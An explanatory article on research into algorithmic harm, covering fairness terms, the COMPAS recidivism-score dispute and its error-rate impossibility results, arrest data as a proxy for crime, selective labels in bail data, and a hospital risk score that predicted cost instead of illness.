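# Research on algorithmic harm as evidence of how AI systems fail, from health care to credit scoring

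## What research on algorithmic harm studies, and the terms it uses

Algorithmic harm is a setback to a person's or group's interests that an automated system helps cause. Such systems rank loan applicants, match faces to photographs, flag families for child-protection visits, choose which job advertisements people see and, more recently, write text on request. Since the early 2010s, journalists and researchers in computer science, economics, medicine and law have documented cases in which these systems served some groups worse than others, often along lines of race, sex or income. These fields use the same words in different senses, which causes a good deal of confusion in the literature.

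### A worked example

Suppose a county can offer intensive help (a caseworker and some rent money) to 200 households at risk of losing their homes, and 1,000 apply. The county buys software that gives each household a *risk score*, a number that ranks people by the predicted chance or size of some outcome. The vendor trained a model on past tenants' records to predict whether a landlord would file for eviction in court within a year. That recorded outcome is the *label*. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. The county wants to stop people losing their homes, but the data it has are court filings. It offers help to every household whose score passes a cut-off, called the *threshold*.

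The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the standard result that if a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, the rule that makes the fewest errors flags everyone whose chance of the outcome exceeds one half. If false alarms are more harmful, the threshold should be higher. In the county, the threshold instead depends on the budget and is set so that 200 households score above it.

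Before relying on the software, the county computes scores for a year without acting on them. This precaution matters because the usual error measures assume that a prediction doesn't affect the outcome. Once caseworkers start helping the flagged households, some landlords who would have filed don't, and correct predictions look like false alarms. Half the applicants were born in the country and half abroad. The results of the trial year are as follows.

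| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 500 | 500 |
| Landlord filed for eviction | 150 | 100 |
| Flagged, and landlord filed | 105 | 40 |
| Flagged, but no filing (*false positives*) | 35 | 20 |
| Not flagged, but landlord filed (*false negatives*) | 45 | 60 |
| Base rate | 30% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 60% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, here 35 of 350 and 20 of 400. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. Misses are the harmful errors in this case, because a missed household goes without help, while a wrongly flagged one gets help it may not have needed. False positives are the errors that hurt defendants when a score leads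 to punishment, as with COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

The table may also make the software look more accurate than it is. Suppose landlords often tell tenants born abroad to leave and never go to court. Those households lose their homes, but the records list them under "no filing", so the software's failure to flag most of them is counted as correct. The real miss rate for tenants born abroad is then probably above 60 percent, and it can't be calculated from court filings. A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness had the same kind of fault.

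Deleting the applicant's birthplace from the data would not help much either, because many other features correlate slightly with group membership and a model can combine them. In the textbook's example, a single visit to Pinterest does very little to help predict whether the visitor is a woman, but a whole browsing history helps a lot. With enough features, a model trained without the sensitive attribute can end up computing essentially the same function as one trained with it.

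### Disparity, discrimination, harm and wrong

The gap between 30 and 60 percent is a *disparity*, a measured difference between groups, which may or may not be unjust or unlawful. Many people would call the software biased. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) calls "biased" an overloaded word that, in popular media, has come to mean that a model's performance differs unjustifiably between groups. Used that way, the word combines a measurement with a judgment. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in software that processes language and found that the papers used the word for quite different behaviours, often without explaining who is harmed by them or why.

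*Discrimination* is narrower than disparity. It concerns socially salient categories that have been the basis for unjustified and systematically adverse treatment. US law protects several of these, including race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. A difference in error rates between tenants who pay rent on the first of the month and those who pay on the fifteenth is a disparity but not discrimination, because payment date is not such a category. US law also recognises *disparate impact*, in which a seemingly neutral practice burdens a protected group without adequate justification, so the county could be liable even if nobody there intended to discriminate.

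Whether the county is in legal trouble depends partly on what caused the gap, which is hard to establish when people decide by impression. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that an algorithm can make the cause easier to find, because its builders had to specify the outcome it predicts. A lawyer can ask the county why it chose court filings as that outcome. This advantage shrinks once staff start overriding the score, because their reasons are still hard to establish.

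*Harm* and *wrong* also mean different things. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, complain that most articles on algorithmic harm never define harm. They take their own account from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm is a setback to an interest, and a person has an interest in anything whose condition leaves her better or worse off, such as her health or a degree of freedom from interference. A wrong is unjust treatment, meaning a morally indefensible act or omission.

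Harm and wrong can each occur without the other. If an employer's software justifiably selects a worker for a layoff, the worker is harmed but not wronged. The same is true of a cancer patient when a well-chosen dose of radiation damages her body. A company wrongs a qualified applicant if its hiring program rejects her because she belongs to a protected group. But the rejection doesn't harm her, in the sense of setting back her interests, if she disliked the company, would have turned down the job, and happily takes one elsewhere.

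Landlords in the county filed to evict 250 households, but there are only 200 places for help, so at least 50 households facing eviction will go without it under any rule. A household that narrowly misses out under a defensible ranking suffers a setback but has no grievance against the county. Its complaint would be stronger if it missed out because its landlord evicts people in a way that leaves no court record, and that complaint would stand even if a cousin lent the household the rent.

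Diberardino and colleagues think the distinction between harms and wrongs matters because a wrong places heavier duties on companies and regulators than a harm does, so researchers who write "harm" when they mean "wrong" understate their case. The distinction also matters for reading the evidence, because statistics can show that people ended up worse off, but calling that outcome "indefensible" also requires a moral or legal argument.

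Feinberg's definition has its own difficulty because it relies on a comparison. A person is harmed if she is worse off than she would have been without the activity. Philosophers have produced counterexamples, such as an injury that prevents a greater one, which the definition does not count as a harm. The county's practical problem is choosing what to compare the software with. Compared with no programme at all, the software has made nobody worse off, but compared with a lottery, or with caseworkers choosing by interview, it may well have left some households without homes they would otherwise have had.

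Researchers divide harms into two broad types. An *allocative harm* is an unjust loss of a resource or opportunity, such as a loan, a job or medical care, so the term already implies a wrong. A *representational harm* is a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group, or the absence of any portrayal. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, credit the researcher Kate Crawford with proposing the study of representational harms in a 2017 conference talk, when most work dealt with allocation.

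Representational harm is the harder of the two to pin down. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish three behaviours of text-generating systems that cause it:

- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a mark of real membership.
- Demeaning also sets a group apart, and lowers its standing, without making the trait a test of membership.
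- Erasure flattens real differences, for instance by denying that a group exists.

On their account, the harm is the further entrenchment of a social hierarchy, and it happens when the system produces the output. Someone who holds strictly to Feinberg might require more, because he classed many unpleasant experiences as mere hurts and offences, which become harms only when serious enough to impede an interest.

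### How the field formed

Arguments about fair prediction are older than machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers debated for more than a decade how to tell whether a way of selecting people was fair. They proposed several competing definitions, but had largely dropped the subject by the end of the 1970s. In an early case of harm by software, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that followed its past admissions. As many as 60 women and ethnic-minority applicants a year lost their chance of a place because of the program between 1982 and 1986. In the 1990s, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum analyzed bias in computer systems in general, using "bias" to mean only discrimination that is both systematic and unfair.

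The present field dates from the mid-2010s. In 2014 a White House review of "big data" warned that automated decisions could have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent. That December, a one-day workshop in Montreal took up the warning at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's programme, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, included questions about which formal properties would make a classifier fair and how to test whether an existing one complied with a policy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attended and described the workshop in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She was delighted that it had happened, because when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else who was thinking about them.

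By February 2018 the workshop had grown into a conference, then named FAT*. It met in New York that month with 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 expected attendees, according to a press release from ACM FAccT. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, in 2019 and took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) wrote that the field had grown from a niche topic with "a trickle of papers" to a major subfield in about two years, but that understanding of its basic questions was still in its infancy. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports 985 submissions, up from 812 a year earlier, and 325 accepted papers.

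In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) reviewed the conference's proceedings from 2018 to 2021 and found an outsized share of machine learning and of quantitative work on fairness, at the expense of policy and governance. The balance appears similar in 2026, when 115 accepted papers were mainly about evaluation and 30 were mainly about law and policy.

Much of the evidence on harm came from other fields. Economists contributed the *matched-pair test*, an experiment in which researchers submit cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name. In a field experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names suggesting different races and compared the callbacks. The same design works on software. Medical researchers had patient records, which contain outcomes as well as predictions.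 Journalists obtained court files and interviewed the people in them.

### From a measured difference to a harm

The claim that the county's software harms tenants born abroad requires three things to be true. First, the software must treat them differently from other tenants, as the gap in miss rates suggests it does. Second, that difference must change decisions, which it will not do if caseworkers ignore the score or correct for the cases it tends to miss. Third, the decisions must leave people worse off, which here means that some households lost homes that the help would have saved.

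*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar chain, borrowed from safety engineering. A system has measurable attributes, a hazard arises when an attribute goes outside safe bounds, and people may then experience harm. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers. Of the 367 measures that dealt with fairness, 87.5 percent assessed the model or its output, and across the whole collection they found little on how a measure related to harm that anyone had experienced. Their database search stopped at August 2023 and covered only computing venues, so it leaves out much of the work in economics and medicine that tracks what happens to people. Blodgett and colleagues had earlier found the same gap in language research. Of the 146 papers they reviewed, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, and four proposed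 a way to measure or reduce it.

An association inside a model does not establish that the model treats applicants differently. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight language models to guess social status from Chilean surnames. Seven assigned a clearly higher probability of high status to elite surnames than to common ones, by 7 to 62 percentage points. The same eight models then scored invented applications that were identical apart from the name. For five, an elite surname changed the score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a margin fixed in advance. The results for the other three were borderline or imprecise.

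Two studies of child protection go beyond an algorithm's predictions to examine staff decisions and harm to children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares staff decisions before and after an agency introduced a risk score. The share of reports that staff passed on for investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. Other changes at the agency may have contributed to these shifts, and the comparison does not show whether any child was safer. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment, measured harm to children with and without an algorithmic tool available to staff. Its estimates imply that access to the tool narrowed the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income by 50 to 80 percent.

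How far a study can get depends largely on its design.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical results | Which combinations of error rates are possible | Whether a given system has them |
| Tests by outsiders | That a system treats groups differently and, on a live platform, sometimes that decisions change | What happened to the people affected |
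| Institutional records | Different treatment, often changed decisions, sometimes later outcomes | What would have happened without the score |
| Trials of scores in use | Changed decisions, and worse or better outcomes if the trial follows people long enough | Whether another agency would see the same |
| Official inquiries | That identifiable people ended up worse off, and how | How common such cases are |
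| Catalogues of harm | That somebody reported a harm | Its frequency, and often its cause |

Representational harm fits the chain less neatly, because a demeaning output can reach its audience without an official's decision. The researcher can leave out the link about decisions, but she still has to show an effect on what people believe or how they feel, unless she accepts the view of Corvi and colleagues that reproducing the hierarchy is itself the harm.

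Nearly all of these methods were developed for systems that do one task. A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, can do many tasks its developer did not specify. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that this is hard to reconcile with the usual view that fairness depends on context. Such a model often has no fixed label, threshold or population against which to count its errors, and the same model may rank job applicants in one office and summarise medical notes in another. Researchers therefore cannot assume *transfer*, meaning that a finding about one kind of system holds for another, and have to test for it.

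## The COMPAS dispute and the mathematics of unequal error rates

In 2016 ProPublica and the software company Northpointe, now called Equivant, examined the same defendants in Florida and disagreed about whether Northpointe's risk score was biased against Black defendants. The score was called COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Each side had figures that supported it. Within a year, researchers had proved that no realistic score could have met both sides' standards of fairness, because the known reoffending rates of Black and white defendants differed.

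### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica, a US nonprofit investigative newsroom, describes its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to hold before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They then searched court records up to April 1, 2016, for new offences, matching people by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

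The reporters counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, the period Northpointe's guide gave for the score. They excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The reporters treated any score above "low" as a flag. These are their results for the two largest groups.

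| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

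Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, and among those with a new arrest, it had failed to flag white defendants much more often. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Differences in age and criminal history explain only part of the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the same data and found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

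Northpointe's reply rested on the last row of the table, which shows that the share of flagged defendants who reoffended was nearly the same for both groups. A judge doesn't yet know who will reoffend, and wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to do so. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*, and Chouldechova calls its equality across groups *predictive parity*. Other critics of ProPublica checked *calibration*, the property that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. COMPAS roughly passed that test for race too.

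COMPAS scores were not equally calibrated for women and men. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) found that women in Broward County with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who read the scores the same way for everyone would have overestimated the risk that women posed.

ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used in the field, but it took three years for anyone to point out a mistake in how the reporters had selected people. To be followed for two years by April 2016, a person had to be scored before April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had dropped people with later scores if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Without them, the base rates fall to 43 percent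 for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55 and 49 percent. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds, but anyone who took the base rates from its files has used inflated numbers.

### Why the error rates had to differ

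Chouldechova's explanation takes a few lines of algebra. For a group of N people, let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value.

In this group pN people reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags and false alarms make up the rest, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct flag. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

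FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This holds for any yes-or-no prediction, whether a person or an algorithm makes it.

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of those flagged reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the score misses 40 percent of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4). In the group with a base rate of 50 percent, 500 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 300 of them. For those 300 to be 60 percent of all flags, the score must also flag 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 percent. In the group with a base rate of 30 percent, 300 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 180 of them. It also flags 120 of the 700 who don't reoffend, or about 17 percent. People who don't reoffend are therefore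 more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate, even though PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

To lower the higher-rate group's false positive rate from 40 percent to the other group's 17 percent while keeping PPV at 0.6, the score would have to miss about 74 percent of the higher-rate group's reoffenders. Chouldechova did the same calculation for Broward County. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to match the rate for white defendants, with PPV equal across the groups, would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to around 70. She suggested that it might sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

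Her result concerns a single cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar one for the scores themselves, read as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
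- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three fairness standards only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, but that score is useless because it doesn't distinguish one person from another.

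The proof starts from calibration, which implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy (1 − p)x + py = p, where p is the group's base rate. For base rates of 50 and 30 percent, the equations are 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3. Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. A second theorem shows that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

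COMPAS was far from perfect. In ProPublica's analysis, its risk categories correctly ordered a random pair of defendants about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Given Broward's base rates, a score about as reliable for both groups was bound to show some imbalance in its errors. The theorems don't determine how large that imbalance had to be, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which condition to give up.

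### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The case for caring about error rates is that errors have victims. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule under which flagged defendants get a long sentence and everyone else a short one. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the gap between the long and short sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant twelve months in jail and no flag meant none, Broward's Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. (Judges don't follow scores this mechanically.)

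Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the arithmetic but think error rates are the wrong measure of fairness. They argue that a fair rule estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same threshold to everyone. Such a rule will usually produce unequal error rates, because a group's error rate depends on how risk is spread within the group as well as on the threshold.

Suppose every defendant has either a 60 percent or a 20 percent risk of reoffending, the score gets each person's risk exactly right, and the court detains everyone at 60 percent. In a group of 1,000 where half the people are high-risk, the court detains 500, including 200 of the 600 who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 33 percent. In another group of 1,000 where a quarter are high-risk, it detains 250, including 100 of the 700 who would not have reoffended, so the rate is 14 percent.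 The rates differ even though the court treated any two people with the same risk identically. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. Discrimination concerns the standard that people at the threshold have to meet, while error rates also average over people far from it.

False positive rates can also fall for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who begin to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people. Most of the new defendants pose little risk of violence, and the court releases them. This increases the number of Black defendants who don't go on to commit violence, while the number wrongly detained stays the same. The false positive rate for Black defendants goes down, although the policy has arguably hurt them. In the Broward data, one way to equalise the groups' false positive rates was to throw away information about Black defendants until their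 scores were barely better than random.

Forcing error rates to match can also do harm. In Broward, the most efficient way to equalise false positive rates would be to detain white defendants at a lower level of risk than Black defendants. Since much violent crime takes place within communities, Black residents would also suffer more of the harm from releasing riskier defendants. The law article *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) similarly describes adjusting algorithms to equalise predictions by race as superficial at best and counterproductive at worst.

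Northpointe's defence is still incomplete, because a calibrated score can discriminate. Suppose a bank wants to turn away Black applicants, who live mostly in postal areas where defaults are common. It scores applicants by postal area alone and ignores their income and credit history. As long as Black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can nonetheless use them to refuse nearly all its Black applicants, including many who would have qualified had it looked at their finances. US banks once did something similar, known as redlining, which is now illegal. Calibration shows that the same score means the same risk in both groups, but not whether someone left out information that would have distinguished good risks from bad ones.

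### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Both sides in the Broward dispute counted new arrests, which are only a proxy for the new crimes the court wants to know about. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants who were not arrested again after release had presumably reoffended. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, every figure in ProPublica's table is suspect, including the ones Northpointe relied on.

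Suppose that 40 percent of each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates would be 30 and 20 percent. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests would then rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. The theorems would still apply, but the unequal base rates they depend on would be a product of policing. Although Corbett-Davies and Goel criticize error rates, they call this kind of fault in the label perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

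The size of the distortion remains uncertain. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate it for four scores in current use, not including COMPAS. They took arrest records from Harris County, Texas, used two national surveys to estimate how often offences by each group lead to arrest, and added the estimated undetected offences to people's records. On a 100-point scale, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people of the same age band and sex with similar arrests. When the comparison matched people on estimated offending instead, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points. Since part of each record is simulated, these estimates depend on the accuracy of the surveys and of the assumptions about who committed the undetected offences.

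One common response is to predict only arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent incidents that police had recorded in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. For murder and rape, arrest rates were similar for Black and white offenders. For assault and robbery, they were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places with larger shares of Black offenders. On those figures, arrest records would understate violent offending by Black people relative to white people, the reverse of what researchers usually suspect for drug crime. The skew depends on the offence and the place, so no single correction would remove it. *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) reports that most tests for bias in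 these tools effectively treat arrest as an unbiased measure of crime.

### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

Even a perfect record of crime would not show whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed an offence if released. Researchers can observe these outcomes only for people whom judges release, a difficulty they call the *selective labels* problem.

Data on released defendants can misstate the risk for defendants as a whole. Suppose 100 defendants have the same long criminal record, and 50 of them would get into trouble if released. The judge notices things that the data leave out, such as a relative in the courtroom who offers to take the defendant in. She releases the 40 who seem steadiest, and 10 of them get into trouble. A model trained on her releases would estimate the risk for people with long records at 25 percent, half the true figure. If judges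 also choose whom to release differently by race, estimates of a score's error rates can be wrong by different amounts for each group.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found a way around this using 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, handled by 268 judges. The city assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so judges working at the same court and time see much the same mix of defendants, but some release far more of them than others. If a judge released everybody, that judge's cases would show how often defendants in general commit *pretrial misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. No judge does, so the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the share that the judge released, separately for Black and white defendants, and extended the line to a release rate of 100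 percent. The estimated misconduct rate was about 35 percent for white defendants and 44 percent for Black defendants.

They then built a model to predict misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. They set its threshold to recommend release for 73 percent of defendants, the city's actual release rate. They extrapolated across judges a second time to estimate how often the model would recommend releasing people who would go on to commit misconduct. Overall, the model recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants of equal risk. "Equal risk" here means that the defendants would have behaved the same way if released, which the method can estimate for groups but not for individuals.

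Most of the difference came from defendants who would have committed misconduct. The estimates imply that the model would release about 65 percent of these defendants if they were white and 49 percent if they were Black. Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, the racial gap was small and became statistically clear only when the model released fewer people. The New York disparity was mostly leniency towards white defendants who would go on to miss court or get arrested, whereas ProPublica's best-known finding concerned people whom COMPAS had flagged but who did not reoffend.

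Selective labels mattered little in this case, since a naive calculation using only released defendants gave an estimate 1.2 points lower. That is reassuring for the Broward figures, though judges elsewhere may differ in whom they release. The method also assumes that the line continues as expected beyond the most lenient judges. Three ways of extending it gave gaps between 7.9 and 8.6 points.

Arnold and colleagues call the 8-point gap discrimination, and their definition explicitly includes disparities that come from accurate use of group differences in risk. Their measure is a weighted average of gaps in error rates. Given misconduct rates of 35 and 44 percent, Corbett-Davies and Goel would expect a single threshold applied to everyone to produce some gap. The two papers therefore differ less about the facts than about what "discrimination" should cover.

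### What a gap in error rates proves

A gap in false positive rates shows that mistakes burden one group more than another, at least as the available records define a mistake. Among Broward defendants who had no new arrest, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Anyone harmed by that label has a reason to object, whatever the developer intended and even if the scores were calibrated.

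The gap in error rates does not prove that COMPAS held Black defendants to a stricter standard. If it had flagged them at lower levels of risk, we would expect flagged Black defendants to reoffend less often than flagged white defendants. In Barenstein's corrected data, they were rearrested somewhat more often, at 55 percent compared with 49 percent. This is weak evidence against a stricter standard, because the positive predictive value also depends on how risk is spread within each group, and heavier policing of Black people could have produced the same difference.

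Equal error rates would not have shown that the score was fair either, because worse predictions can produce them. To find out whether a score discriminates, a researcher would have to compare people close to the threshold, check whether the developer left out information that would have helped one group, and test the scores against a record of behaviour that doesn't depend on who gets caught, which criminal courts do not have.

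## Hospital records: a risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals have better records than criminal courts for checking a risk score. Courts learn about crime mainly through arrests, but a hospital can compare a patient's score with her blood pressure or blood sugar. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. This happened because the manufacturer had trained the model to predict how much patients would cost, not how ill they were, and Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients.

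### The care programme and its score

Care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending for the coming year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

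Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample and 19 percent of the people enrolled in the programme, but they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. A head count could therefore mislead by suggesting that the programme favoured Black patients, so the researchers compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

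Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of illness, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. The researchers also looked at test results, which showed the same pattern. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this gap. They took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among the patients automatically put forward, the share who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This probably overstates what a better score could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the score was supposed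 to predict, and a real score would not have that information.

### How an accurate prediction produced the gap

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore roughly calibrated by race, the kind of evidence that defenders of COMPAS relied on. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year.

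Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are equally ill, but the health system spends $3,000 a year on each chronic condition in group A and $2,000 on each in group B. A hospital has 80 places in its programme and gives them to the people with the highest predicted costs.

| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Yearly cost, group A | Yearly cost, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 930 | up to $9,000 | up to $6,000 |
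| 4 | 40 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 20 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | 10 | $18,000 | $12,000 |

Suppose the model has no data on group membership but predicts next year's costs perfectly from last year's bills, which are a third lower in group B for the same illnesses. The 80 people with predicted costs of $12,000 or more get the places, 70 of them in group A and 10 in group B. A person needs four conditions to get in from group A and six from group B. If the hospital had instead ranked people by number of conditions and drawn lots to break ties, each group would have received about 40 places.

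A model that predicted cost more accurately would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the difference in spending more closely.

Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain why Black patients at the hospital cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have more trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that distrust of doctors and discrimination by them may also contribute. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which patients with Black doctors accepted more preventive care. The hospital's data show that Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, but not how much each cause contributed.

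### What happened when the researchers changed the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, but each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
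|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores. But that group accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending than the group chosen by predicted cost.

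Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the programme is for. Predicting cost was a reasonable choice in some respects, since one aim of these programmes is to save money and insurers already have good cost data. It was also common practice in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care. On that view, even a health system that only wanted to cut costs should have predicted avoidable costs instead of total costs.

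Doctors did little to correct the score. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, 18.3 percent of those enrolled would have been Black. The actual figure was 19.2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 26.9 percent.

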